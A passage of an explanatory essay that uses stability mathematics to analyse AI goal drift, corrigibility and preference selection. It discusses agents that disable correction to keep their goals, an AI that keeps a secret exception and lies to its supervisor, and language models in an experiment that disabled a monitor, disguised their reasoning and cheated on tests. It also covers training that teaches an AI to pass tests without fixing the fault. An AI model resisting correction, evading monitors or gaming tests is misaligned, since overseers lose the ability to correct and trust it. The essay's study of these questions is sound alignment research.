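If an argument still causes disagreements that nobody can resolve, the institution can keep its systems from encountering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical or even technological progress. This would prevent disturbances but add no restoring force. Finnveden and colleagues consider their argument about storage solid but are less certain about drift, because they have no argument that rules out every source of it. They still think an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate internal drift in practice. They note that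 the goal itself determines whether a changed verdict counts as drift or as a proper response to new facts.

### Metagoals and the contraction mapping theorem

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Goertzel expects a capable AI to work around any part of itself that its designers make unchangeable. It could adapt its other parts to compensate, or persuade or bribe someone to change the fixed part. He proposes instead giving the AI a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

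His starting point is the contraction mapping theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922. Let F be a law of motion on a space with a distance d. The space must be complete, which means that any sequence whose members crowd ever closer together has a limit in the space. If there is a number c < 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) for all x and y,

then F has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application of F leads there from every start. To see why, apply the condition to a state and its successor. Each step is then at most c times as long as the one before, so the path has a finite length and converges. There cannot be two fixed points, because F would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

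Goertzel's simplest metagoal looks similar. It compares the system's goals G at intervals of length N and requires that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t−N)).

Each change in goals must therefore be smaller than c times the previous change. A system whose goals have stopped changing cannot meet this condition as literally stated, so "at most" would be better than "smaller than". In this version the metagoal and the distance d are fixed. Goertzel then lets the system edit the metagoal too, if changes to the metagoal shrink in the same way.

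Finally, he lets the system revise d, its measure of how different two goals are, and use its current d to measure how much d has changed. To analyse this case, he introduces a fixed "super-metric", a distance between combinations of goals, metagoal and metric. The system does not use the super-metric to make decisions.

### Shrinking steps and forgotten starts

The theorem is about two starting points under one law, while the metagoal is about two successive changes in one system. A law that meets the theorem's condition also has shrinking steps, but a law with shrinking steps may not meet the condition. In the table, two robots start with w at 0.3 and 0.7. Under the first law, w closes a fifth of its distance to 0.5 at each step. Under the second, w first rises by 0.04, and each later rise is 0.8 times the previous one.

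| Step | Pull towards 0.5: robot A | Pull towards 0.5: robot B | Shrinking steps only: robot A | Shrinking steps only: robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.898 |
| Long run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Both laws satisfy the metagoal for any c above 0.8, but only the pull towards 0.5 makes the effect of the robots' starting points fade. Robot A follows the same path under both laws, so someone who watched only Robot A could not tell which law it was following.

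If the metagoal only requires each step to be less than c times the previous one, the steps' total length is at most the first step times 1 + c + c² + …, which equals the first step divided by 1 − c. With a first step of 0.1 and c = 0.8, the goal settles within 0.5 of its start. For a robot that starts at w = 0.5, this bound doesn't rule out any value of w. The robot could move to 0.6, then almost to 0.68 and 0.744, and end up spending nearly all its time on chess without violating the metagoal.

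Mathematicians call a law with shrinking steps a graphic contraction. Abbas, Negashs and Bogale (2026), in *Perimetric Contractions and Their Iterates in Complete b-Metric Spaces*, state the standard result that, in a complete space and under a mild continuity condition, every start leads to some fixed point. *An Entourage Approach to the Contraction Principle in Uniform Spaces* (2013) calls a law with this property a "weakly Picard operator", and a "Picard operator" if all starts lead to the same fixed point. Abbas and colleagues give the identity map as an example of a graphic contraction. It leaves every state where it is, so all its steps are zero and it meets the shrinking-step condition without correcting anything.

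The fixed points of a continuous graphic contraction are semistable, because a state that starts near one takes a short first step and so has a short path overall.

The metagoal therefore works like friction on a particle with no spring to pull it back. Suppose the robot has settled at 0.5 and a fault moves w to 0.7. The last change was 0.2, so the next must be below 0.16. Staying at 0.7 meets this condition, but jumping straight back to 0.5 does not. The robot could return in two smaller steps, but the metagoal gives it no reason to. The fault also allows more change, because steps that start at 0.16 can add up to 0.8.

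Goertzel compares the metagoal to a restoring force and to the damping of an oscillator. The metagoal does provide damping, but it has no equivalent of the spring that supplies an oscillator's restoring force. To show that the equilibrium is unique, he argues that the metagoal reduces, on average, the difference between two systems with different goals. But each system compares its goals only with its own earlier goals, so both can obey the metagoal and keep different goals for ever, like the robots at 0.5 and 0.9. Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches, and he lists the existence of several stable sets of goals among the ways the argument could fail.

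The gap in the argument matters most under noise. Goertzel expects random disturbances to leave the goals fluctuating slightly around an equilibrium. Suppose a random shock with a typical size of 0.001 arrives at every step. If the robot also moves w a fifth of the way towards a fixed reference at each step, w typically stays within 0.002 of that reference. If each change in w is instead 0.8 times the previous change plus a new shock, a typical shock eventually moves w by 0.005. The individual changes are still only about 0.002, but after 1,000 steps w is typically 0.16 away from its starting point.

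If the system can edit the metagoal, the metagoal may also settle somewhere new, so allowing such edits doesn't close this gap. Goertzel treats c as fixed. If the system could edit it, successive increases of 0.1, 0.079 and 0.063 would shrink as required but still raise c from 0.8 to 1.04. Changes in goals would then no longer have to shrink.

Letting the robot edit its metric creates another loophole. After moving w from 0.5 to 0.6, it could adopt a metric that gives differences above 0.6 only 0.7 times the weight of differences below it. A second increase of 0.1 would then count as a smaller step than the first, even though w moved just as far. Goertzel's argument works only if changes that shrink by the system's own metric also shrink by the fixed super-metric, which he does not prove.

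Proving a full contraction would raise a different problem, because if all starting goals lead to one fixed point, the system loses its original goals, including those its designers gave it. The designers would want this only if the fixed point were the right goal. In the one-line model they choose the fixed point by setting r, but the theorem only guarantees that one exists.

Goertzel also proposes looser metagoals for systems that should keep developing. One limits each change to a size k, which restricts only the speed of change. With k = 0.001, w can still cross its whole range in 1,000 steps. Here he relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous law on a compact, convex set has a fixed point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that other states approach that point, as the circling preference shows. Goertzel therefore relies on the system itself to search for modifications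 that bring it closer to a fixed point.

In a later paper, *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) do compare two agents that start in different states, x and y. They require that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) + ε, where d is the distance between two states and F updates an agent's goals together with settings such as arousal and focus. If c < 1, the agents end up at most about ε/(1 − c) apart, which is 0.05 for ε = 0.01 and c = 0.8.

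Their agent also has explicit references, which are target ranges for needs such as competence and reducing uncertainty. The further a need is from its target range, the stronger the agent's urge to act on it. These ranges regulate needs, but they would not by themselves restore a changed goal. At the end of each cycle, the agent moves its motivational state part of the way towards a target state. If the target state were fixed, this would be the one-line model. But if the agent derives the target state from its present state, moving only part of the way may just slow the change. Mikeda and Goertzel say they have not yet fully connected the agent's rule for scoring actions to the contraction condition.

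### Protecting the reference and the comparison

Damage to a restoring force can go unnoticed. If a fault reduces a from 0.1 to 0.01 while w is at 0.5, w doesn't move. The damage shows only after the next displacement, which takes 69 steps to halve instead of 7. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger in agents that can edit how they learn or which edits they accept. Such an agent can keep up its short-term performance while weakening the effect of future corrections. Goertzel's list of possible failures includes gradual erosion of the metagoal and a distance measure that misses important differences.

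Finnveden and colleagues propose repeated tests in simulated crises, which would reveal some of this damage before a real displacement. But a system could pass every test and misbehave only in situations the testers cannot simulate, such as seeing the factors of an extremely large number.

An agent that wants to keep its present goal may also deliberately disable the restoring force. At w = 0.5 the robot has good reason to protect the reference, because the reference matches its goal. At 0.7 it would lose 0.2² = 0.04 per step, by its present standard, if the force returned it to 0.5. Suppose the force acts in a single step unless the robot disables it first, and that disabling it causes a loss equivalent to 0.001 per step. Disabling it is worthwhile only if the squared displacement exceeds 0.001, so the basin of attraction extends about 0.03 to either side of 0.5. The robot accepts correction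 within the basin but keeps its new goal outside it. Raising the loss from disabling the force to 0.01 widens the basin to 0.1 on either side. Designers could raise this loss by making the reference and the comparison hard for the robot to reach, for instance by leaving both to another agent.

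## An agent that defers to another agent's preferences

A robot can use another agent's preferences as its reference. Suppose it is meant to act on the preferences of an overseer, which may be a person or a group, but it is slightly wrong about what the overseer wants. In 2017 Paul Christiano compared how two kinds of agent would handle such an error when building their successors.

An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so they inherit any error in those preferences. A corrigible agent, which wants its overseer to be able to correct it, prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can do so even while it is wrong about what the overseer prefers, because it knows that the overseer would want the agent to understand those preferences better.

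Suppose the first version is off by 0.2. The ordinary agent's successors all stay off by 0.2, so zero error is neutrally stable for that agent, as it is for the maximiser that protects its utility function. If the corrigible agent halves the error with each successor, the error shrinks towards zero, so zero error is asymptotically stable for that agent.

Christiano concludes that designers don't have to give an agent exactly the right values. They only have to get close enough that the agent wants to be corrected, and a neighbourhood of starting preferences then lies in the same basin of attraction. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values has no margin for error, since a slight difference in those values would make the two adversaries. His argument is informal, and he accepts that some small changes to a mind could still push it out of the basin.

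### When both states move

So far the overseer has stood still. But people change their minds under the influence of the systems they use, and a reference that follows the agent restores less. The following model is an illustration, not Christiano's own. Let a be the agent's preference state and o the overseer's, with

a′ = −k(a − o)
o′ = m(a − o).

The constant k measures how strongly the agent defers to the overseer, and m measures how strongly the agent influences the overseer. Neither is negative, and at least one is positive.

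Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap a − o shrinks at the rate k + m. The weighted sum ma + ko never changes, because its rate of change is −mk(a − o) + km(a − o) = 0. The eigenvalues say the same thing. They solve λ² + (k + m)λ = 0, so they are −(k + m), which belongs to the gap, and 0, which belongs to displacements that move both states by the same amount. Once the gap has closed, both states have the same value, and the constant sum fixes it at

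(ma₀ + ko₀)/(m + k).

With k = 0.9, m = 0.1, a₀ = 1 and o₀ = 0, both end at 0.1.

| Time units | Agent a | Overseer o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.007 |
| Long run | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A gap of zero between the agent's preference and the overseer's is asymptotically stable, but the value they share is only neutrally stable. (The two linked tastes are the case k = m.) Pushing the agent by 0.2 moves the shared value by 0.02, while pushing the overseer by 0.2 moves it by 0.18, because a deferential agent follows the overseer even when the overseer is mistaken.

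We also can't tell from a closing gap who deferred to whom. With k = 0 and m = 0.1, the agent's preference stays at 1 and the overseer's preference moves to it.

Under noise, the two states can stay close together even while their shared value drifts far. If independent shocks with σ = 0.01 keep hitting both states, the standard deviation of the gap stays at 0.01, while that of the shared value reaches 0.09 after 100 time units and 0.9 after 10,000.

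Christiano also compares a line of corrigible systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where others picture them on a balance beam. The ravine fits the model better than his basin does, because its sides push walkers back to the bottom, but a level floor doesn't determine how far along it they go.

### An overseer with distorted preferences

Wei Dai objects in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. People may give too much weight to the religion or ideology of their time. They may also have bad preferences about how to form preferences, such as rewarding moral certainty with status or choosing advisers who agree with them. Powerful AI will also put them in situations where they don't know which experiences, or which changes to themselves, are safe. Dai therefore treats the overseer and the AI together as one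 agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. Christiano's argument explains how the AI's preferences could move toward the overseer's, but Dai asks whether anything would move both toward those true values.

We can put his question into the model by adding a pull on the overseer towards true values r:

o′ = m(a − o) − h(o − r).

If h is positive, the only equilibrium is a = o = r, and it is asymptotically stable, but convergence to it may be slow. With h = 0.01 and the other constants as before, the gap between a and o still halves in about 0.7 time units, while their shared error takes 77 to halve. If h = 0, every state with a = o is again an equilibrium, and each is neutrally stable. Some of Dai's examples suggest that h could be negative, since a person who listens only to advisers who agree may become more extreme. With h = −0.01, the shared error doubles every 77 time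 units, and the agent's preferences stay close to the person's as both move away from r.

Dai adds that a positive h would weaken the case for corrigibility in particular. If human values have a broad basin of attraction, an AI that tried to learn those values and act on them might also recover from a poor start. This follows only if the AI would reflect in the way that draws people back, because an AI that protected its first guess would keep its errors however broad the human basin was.

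One commenter guessed that the basin is very thin in some directions and very thick in others. In that view, a system could correct itself by looking for mistakes in its reasoning, using its current best idea of what counts as a mistake. If it started close enough to good principles, it would remove errors faster than it introduced them. Mistakes about broad principles of learning are also harder to make than mistakes about particular values. Dai replied that, by a generous estimate, three people in the world were working full time on such questions, so we would need to be lucky enough that the basin is thick in every direction.

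Another commenter doubts that "true values" means anything unless such a basin exists, because we can identify true values only as what careful reflection converges to. On this view, if h is zero, there is no r to be wrong about, and the distortion Dai worries about is undefined. This argument seems not to hold for Dai's plainer examples, since someone who harms themselves out of ignorance has made a mistake even if their reflection would never settle on a complete set of values.

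A third reply defends Christiano by distinguishing ordinary self-improvement from a chain of corrigible agents. When an ordinary agent improves itself, each version takes its values from the version before. In a chain of corrigible agents, every version looks to the same overseers, so an early misreading need not reach the later ones. Overseers may be a little unstable, but the commenter finds it strange to suppose that this would make every successor misread them in the same way. The values could go badly wrong only if the AI nudged the overseers as well. In the model, this is the difference between m = 0, where the agent's initial error disappears, and m > 0, where a share m/(k + m) of it remains. The defence deals with errors that start in the agent, but when m = 0 and h = 0, an error that starts in the overseer passes to the agent in full. The commenter answers that a sufficiently capable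 AI could tell what its overseers want deep down, which amounts to using a better reference than what they say.

Some evidence suggests that m is above zero. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions on the subject they were writing about. It then analyses a richer loop between a model and its users. In each round the model produces several candidates, and users pick one, favouring those that match their current preferences. The model trains on the picks, and the users' preferences drift towards the average of the retrained model's outputs.

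If the model trains only on these picks, the loop can end with the model producing only one item, which users have come to prefer. Any item can take over in this way. If no two items have the same features, each of these outcomes is locally attracting, so an item that starts with a large enough advantage takes over. In the two-variable model, by contrast, the possible end points form a continuous line and none attracts its neighbours. Neutral stability returns when two items have identical features, because the model can then shift from one to the other without changing anything users respond to.

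Wei and colleagues also prove that mixing in enough data from a fixed reference source makes the loop a contraction, so it reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. Their bound allows one round of picking to magnify a difference between two models more than sixfold, so the proof applies only when fixed data makes up over five sixths of the training set. Smaller shares may work in practice. The fixed data has the same role as the pull towards r, but it acts on the model, and the users then follow the model.

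Human overseers and an AI might likewise have several stable outcomes. A commenter on Dai's post points out that the AI would help build the society that raises the next generation of overseers, and says it would be astonishing if this loop had only one possible outcome over several generations. Any lasting outcome would satisfy the people living in it, since otherwise they would correct the AI, but this is not very reassuring if the AI has shaped them to be satisfied.

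### Can a learning agent keep itself in the basin?

The model treats k as a constant, but an agent's willingness to accept correction is part of the agent, and learning may change it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, therefore doubts that corrigibility is stable. He would expect it to last if engineers could measure it and train an agent to have more of it, but nobody can measure it. The agent therefore has to monitor itself, so it must understand what corrigibility is, want it, and know itself well enough to preserve it. New knowledge could damage any of these, as well as the monitoring that is supposed to detect the damage.

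In his example, an AI that tries to do what its supervisor wants learns from psychology books that she cares deeply about her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it comes to care about the friend too. It then wonders what would happen if she turned against him, and resolves to help her with everything except harming him. The exception may never matter, but if she later tells the AI to obey without exceptions, it will keep this one and may lie about it. On that question k has fallen to zero, even though the AI took each step for reasons that came from its wish to serve her.

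Critics replied that any goal can drift like this, so the example is no special reason to doubt corrigibility. One of them expects goals to become more stable as agents become more intelligent, just as a toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will soon press one, while an adult who knows what the buttons do will avoid them. Byrnes agrees that the problem is general, but he had understood corrigibility as the proposed solution to it. He also thinks an agent could become dangerous before it has learned to keep its goals stable. Wanting to keep them stable isn't enough, because an agent can't know what a new thought will do to its goals until it has had the thought. One possible remedy he mentions is a monitor that never learns, such as a stored earlier version of the agent that is allowed to reverse changes. This is similar to the fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues would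 use as judges.

The overseer could also do the correcting, by testing each version and repairing what goes wrong. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the overseer would soon run out of faults it can see. He compares the process to building the first large cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders can quickly find and fix leaks and drag, but they can't test whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can prepare for that only if they understand how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the storm corresponds to the time after it has run large research projects, thought hard about its own motives and redesigned parts of itself.

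In the model's terms, Gillen's correction acts only on the part of the gap that tests reveal. Suppose a gap of 0.3 consists of 0.2 that shows in tests and 0.1 that will show only under new conditions. Repeated correction removes the 0.2 but leaves the 0.1, so the AI's preferences appear asymptotically stable in tests. Training against each fault as it appears can make matters worse, because it may teach the AI to pass the test without removing the cause of the fault.

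A commenter asked why an AI couldn't report such problems as it begins to run into them, while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that it could if the change were gradual, but he thinks most of the changes he has in mind are sudden. People usually realize all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter replied that giving up a habit often still takes a long time, and that people who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. Gillen thinks the iterative approach is almost certain to fail. He based this estimate on imagining possible designs and asking what could go wrong with each, so it depends heavily on how well anyone can imagine an AI that doesn't exist yet.

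### Does every direction need its own correction?

Byrnes also argues that the more ways an agent can change, the less likely it is to sit in a basin of attraction. For a corrigible AI with a million parameters to sit in one, something must pull it back if it drifts along any of the million dimensions, and each dimension adds a condition that could fail.

How much less likely depends on whether the conditions are independent. If there were a million directions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of lacking a pull, the chance that none lacked one would be only 37 per cent. But critics pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out valleys, since a valley floor must be lower than its surroundings in every direction. Valleys exist because the same geological processes shape all the directions together. Similarly, a single proof that 1 + 1 = 2 also shows that the answer is not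 3, 4 or 5.

Another reply is that training and self-modification change a mind in relatively few directions, because most possible changes to a working mind would ruin it. Only those few directions need a pull. With a thousand directions instead of a million, the chance in the example rises to 99.9 per cent. Byrnes was not convinced that the set is small, since every insight an AI might have in its lifetime is a different change to its algorithm. The critic granted that there are a great many such insights, but still few compared with all the thoughts the AI could have.

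Byrnes also worries about faults that occur together, such as a distorted idea of what people want combined with poor self-monitoring. This worry has a mathematical basis, because two faults that would each shrink alone can grow together. Let x and y be the sizes of two faults, with x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = 2x − y. If either fault is held at zero, the other dies out. If both start at 0.01, they stay equal, so x′ = x and both reach 1 after 4.6 time units.

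The number of dimensions therefore matters less than whether one mechanism covers all the directions in which the agent is likely to move. Christiano proposes one, in which the agent notices that the overseer would object to a change and avoids it. One critic argued that dimensions are irrelevant to changes an intelligent agent chooses for itself. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, for example, yet most people's glasses are intact. This is a good answer for changes that the agent recognises as harmful, but the AI that came to care about its supervisor's friend didn't recognise its change as harmful until it no longer wanted to undo it.

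The discussion also distinguished two claims that the phrase "broad basin" combines: that a corrigible agent will stay corrigible, and that a partly corrigible agent will help its overseer make it fully corrigible. Byrnes challenges the second claim by imagining an agent that always does what its supervisor wants unless this would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon. The agent looks more than 99.9 per cent corrigible, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. How closely an agent's behaviour matches that of a corrigible agent is therefore a poor guide to whether it is inside the basin.

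### A goal that accepts updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes a more formal approach, turning almost any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates sent through designated channels. It first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so blocking them in any other way would be wasted effort. It then rewards each action with the value the agent would expect under the original goal if it refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

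Suppose an agent has to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the direct route. It could instead take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The values below are made up, and the bonus is 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2 | 21 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 18 | 18 |
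| Detour to the button, accept | 18 | 19 |

The agent takes the direct route under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts under the new one. Under the new goal, it has no reason to provoke a shutdown request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives. It also has no reason to tamper with its goal, because it receives the reward when it selects an action, before the action has any effect, and it gives no weight to later rewards.

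Hudson tested a similar task in a simulated grid, where there was a 90 per cent chance of a shutdown request. Agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one version of the task and 92 per cent in another, about as often as it was requested. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. One of those groups could not refuse, and in most runs its agents pressed the button instead.

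In another experiment, three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor was reading their reasoning and would shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. Adding the new goal to the instructions cut this to 1 per cent, and cut attempts to disguise their reasoning from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated 92 per cent of the time, about as often as before.

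Like Armstrong's indifference, the transformation removes the agent's resistance to correction but, as the cheating shows, supplies no restoring force. In the two-variable model, the agent's own k is zero, so the people who send the updates must notice a displacement and know which way to correct it. Christiano's corrigible agent would help them do both, because it wants to know what the overseer prefers.

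An agent that accepts any authorised update will also accept a bad one. Hudson warns that the same channel could shift an AI's goal from benefiting society to serving a few private interests. He suggests regulation or oversight bodies to control who may send updates and which updates are allowed.

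## Preferences under selection

A population's preferences can change even if none of its members ever changes its own. If companies make more copies of robots that like chess, a liking for chess becomes more common. The preference state is then a distribution, which gives the share of the population that holds each preference. Under replicator dynamics, the standard law of motion for such a distribution, a preference spreads if its holders do better than average and declines if they do worse. If wᵢ is the share of agents with preference i, fᵢ is their success and f̄ is the average success of the whole population, then

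wᵢ′ = wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Success here means whatever makes agents more numerous, such as offspring, copies or money, and biologists call it fitness. The agents may want something quite different. Preferences that do equally well keep their shares of the population, and a preference that nobody holds stays absent until a mutation introduces it.

### A stable interval of biases

*Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman 2004), an Oxford working paper, studies agents who meet in random pairs and each choose between two strategies. Each agent adds a number x, its bias, to its payoff from strategy 1. The agent chooses based on the biased payoff, but whether its bias spreads depends only on the agent's fitness. The table gives made-up fitness values for two such games.

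| Own choice, other's choice | Coordination game | Prisoners' Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the coordination game, an unbiased player does best by matching the other, and both do better if they match on strategy 1. An agent with a bias above 2 always chooses strategy 1, and one with a bias below −1 always chooses strategy 2. If both biases lie between these values, the pair could settle on either strategy, since neither player would gain by switching alone. The fitness of a bias is then undefined. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) allows for this in a similar model, where the direction of evolution can be indeterminate.

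Norman avoids the problem by letting each player see both biases with a small error. A player who thinks the other's bias might be above 2 must allow for a partner who always chooses 1, and this makes strategy 1 the best choice at slightly lower biases too. The argument repeats downwards from there, while the same argument for strategy 2 spreads upwards from −1. When the errors are very small, the two meet where the biases add up to 1. Two unbiased agents, who care only about fitness, therefore choose strategy 2 and earn 2 each. Two agents with biases of 0.6 and 0.7 choose strategy 1 and earn 4 each. (In a later paper, Norman (2012), in *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, simply assumes that some mechanism picks one outcome for each pair.)

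If every bias in the population is above 0.5, every pair earns 4, so every distribution of biases above 0.5 is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone has a bias of 0.7 and a mutation gives 1 per cent of them a bias of 0.8. The mutants also earn 4 and stay at 1 per cent, so the original distribution is not asymptotically stable. If the mutants instead have a bias of −2, they always choose strategy 2, earn only 2 and die out.

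Stability is therefore a property of the whole set of distributions on the interval, not of any one of them. Norman proves that this set is Lyapunov stable and weakly attracting, so a nearby population converges to some distribution in the set, though not necessarily the one it left. The proof requires the set to be what he calls strongly uninvadable. This means that against any population near the set, the nearby members of the set do at least as well as that population does against itself, and strictly better if that population is outside the set.

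The result depends on how the distance between populations is measured. Norman defines the distance between two distributions as twice the largest difference in the share of the population held by any group of biases, a choice he makes partly for convenience. Moving 1 per cent of the population to an extreme bias is then a displacement of only 0.02, while lowering everyone's bias from 0.51 to 0.49 is a displacement of 2, the largest possible. If the measure treated the second change as small, the set would not attract every nearby population. After that change every pair chooses strategy 2, and since only one bias is present, selection cannot bring back any other.

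The biases that make everyone choose strategy 2 also form an interval, but the corresponding set is not Lyapunov stable. Suppose that everyone has a bias below −1 and earns 2. Mutants with a bias of 1 choose strategy 2 against the others and also earn 2, but they choose strategy 1 with each other and earn 4. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, they spread very slowly at first because they rarely meet each other, but they make up half of the population after about 51 time units.

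### Cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, strategy 1 is cooperation and strategy 2 is defection. Unbiased agents always defect and earn 2 each, although each would earn 4 if both cooperated. The result depends on what Norman calls the marginal bandwagon property, which holds if a player gives up less by cooperating when the other player cooperates than when the other defects. In the table, the player gives up 5 − 4 = 1 if the other cooperates and 2 − 0 = 2 if the other defects, so the property holds.

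An agent with a bias between 1 and 2 then cooperates with a cooperator but not with a defector. Agents with biases between 1.5 and 2 cooperate with each other and earn 4. When they meet an unbiased agent, they see that it will defect, so they defect too. Defectors earn only 2 and die out. Norman proves that the set of distributions on this interval is Lyapunov stable, while the set that supports mutual defection is not.

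The cooperative set does not attract every nearby population, because mutants with a bias above 2 cooperate with everyone and earn 4 like the rest, so selection does not remove them. A rare defector earns 5 against these mutants and 2 against everyone else. If repeated mutations raise the mutants' share above two-thirds, the defector averages more than 4 and defection starts to spread.

If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the marginal bandwagon property would not hold, and the set of biases that lead to mutual defection would be Lyapunov stable and weakly attracting. Cooperation also breaks down if agents cannot observe each other's biases.

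### When mutations never stop

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) examines a case where a stable population survives any rare mutation but not a steady supply of mutations. AI agents run farms that grow hops or barley, trade to brew beer, and divide the beer between people and the farms' own expansion. Each farm follows rules that its trading partners can read, and farms that invest more in expansion get copied more often.

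Farms that simply share with people lose out to selfish ones. A rule against trading with selfish farms helps, but once every farm shares, a farm that drops the rule loses nothing, so the rule can disappear by drift and selfish farms can then spread. Chassang prevents this with a norm that also excludes partners who lack the norm. A population of farms with this norm drives out any rare mutant.

The enforcers' basin of attraction is small, however. Suppose they give half their beer to people, and let u be the share of selfish farms. If each type can trade only with its own kind, a selfish farm invests u on average and an enforcer invests 0.5(1 − u), so the enforcers win only while u is below a third. In a finite population with rare but continuing mutations, chance sometimes pushes u above or below a third, but much more often in the direction of selfishness. With ten farms, enforcers make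 up the whole population only about 0.2 per cent of the time in the long run, and each additional farm roughly halves that figure.

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, an agent that shares, and excludes others, only while its own type has a large enough majority. In his model, a population of these agents lasts even under constant mutation if the thresholds are suitably chosen.

He also ran simulations in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. People received 14 per cent of all beer when the farms started with only a sharing rule, 22 per cent when they also refused to trade with farms that didn't share, and 27 per cent with the full norm. By the last 20 rounds, the average had fallen to about 6 per cent. The language model also rewrote the farms' rules after every round, so selection was not the only cause.

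### Control against selection

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) adds to these models a pull towards a reference preference that somebody has chosen. Suppose a company owns many of the chess and checkers robots and wants each to spend a share k* = 0.5 of its time on chess. It corrects every robot's goal towards k* with strength γ. Customers prefer chess, so robots that play more of it get copied more often.

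Let k be the average goal and V its variance across the robots, and let g be the extra growth a robot gains for each unit by which its goal exceeds the average. A robot with goal kᵢ then grows faster than average by fᵢ − f̄ = g(kᵢ − k). Under replicator dynamics, selection changes the average goal at the rate

Σwᵢ′kᵢ = g·Σwᵢ(kᵢ − k)kᵢ = Vg,

because the last sum is the variance. With control added, the law of motion is

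k′ = −γ(k − k*) + Vg.

The average stops moving when γ(k − k*) = Vg, so the resting point is k* + Vg/γ. With γ = 0.5, V = 0.04 and g = 2, selection pushes the average up at a rate of 0.08, and the offset is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. The robots' average goal therefore settles at 0.66. After a displacement, half of it disappears in 1.4 time units, but the average returns to 0.66 rather than 0.5. Constant selection leaves this permanent error even though the system has a fixed reference, a comparison and a correction.

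The resting point is asymptotically stable if γ is greater than the rate at which the push Vg rises with k. (For several goals at once, γ must exceed the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes, and even then the average may move further away before it returns.) Here V and g are constant, so any positive γ is enough. If chess instead becomes more popular as more robots play it, so that g rises by 5 for each unit of k above the target, the push rises by 0.2 per unit and the offset grows to 0.27. If g rises by 15 per unit, the push rises by 0.6, which is faster than the correction, and the average goal keeps moving away from the target.

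Without control, the law is k′ = Vg, which has no resting point. With a spread of V = 0.04, a reward of only g = 0.01 moves the average by 0.0004 per time unit. If V stays constant, that adds up to 0.4 after 1,000 time units, and on an unbounded scale the average would keep moving for as long as the spread lasted. This is the same structural fragility as that of x′ = 0, with selection as the small added term. But selection can also eliminate the spread. If half of the robots start at 0.3 and half at 0.7, V is 0.04 at first, but the average cannot pass 0.7 without new variants, and V falls to zero as the average approaches 0.7.

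Control also reduces the spread, because it pulls every robot towards the same target, but Qian's formula treats V as fixed. If random changes to individual goals keep renewing the spread and the goals follow a bell curve, V settles at σ²/(2γ), as in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the offset becomes σ²g/(2γ²). Doubling γ from 0.5 to 1 would then cut the offset from 0.16 to 0.04, whereas Qian's formula gives 0.08. This weakens his case for spending on incentives before oversight, but he is right that reducing g to zero would remove the offset at any γ without making the robots more alike.

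Qian tried to test the offset law on populations of language model agents, with predictions and thresholds fixed in advance. The law requires a population whose goals stay dispersed, and he found none. In 72 runs with the model Claude Opus 4.8, the dispersion never exceeded 4.85, while the test required at least 5.31. The agents' goals gathered at attractors, and changes in reward or control produced sudden jumps instead of the gradual shifts the law predicts. Earlier tests on smaller models had failed for other reasons, such as agents not responding to the rewards. Qian now claims the law only as a mathematical result.

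In some runs, lowering g moved every population to the target, while raising γ had no effect. Qian reports this only as an exploratory observation. The system seems more likely to have several basins of attraction than a single resting point that moves smoothly as g and γ change.

### Do goals have a target in the world?

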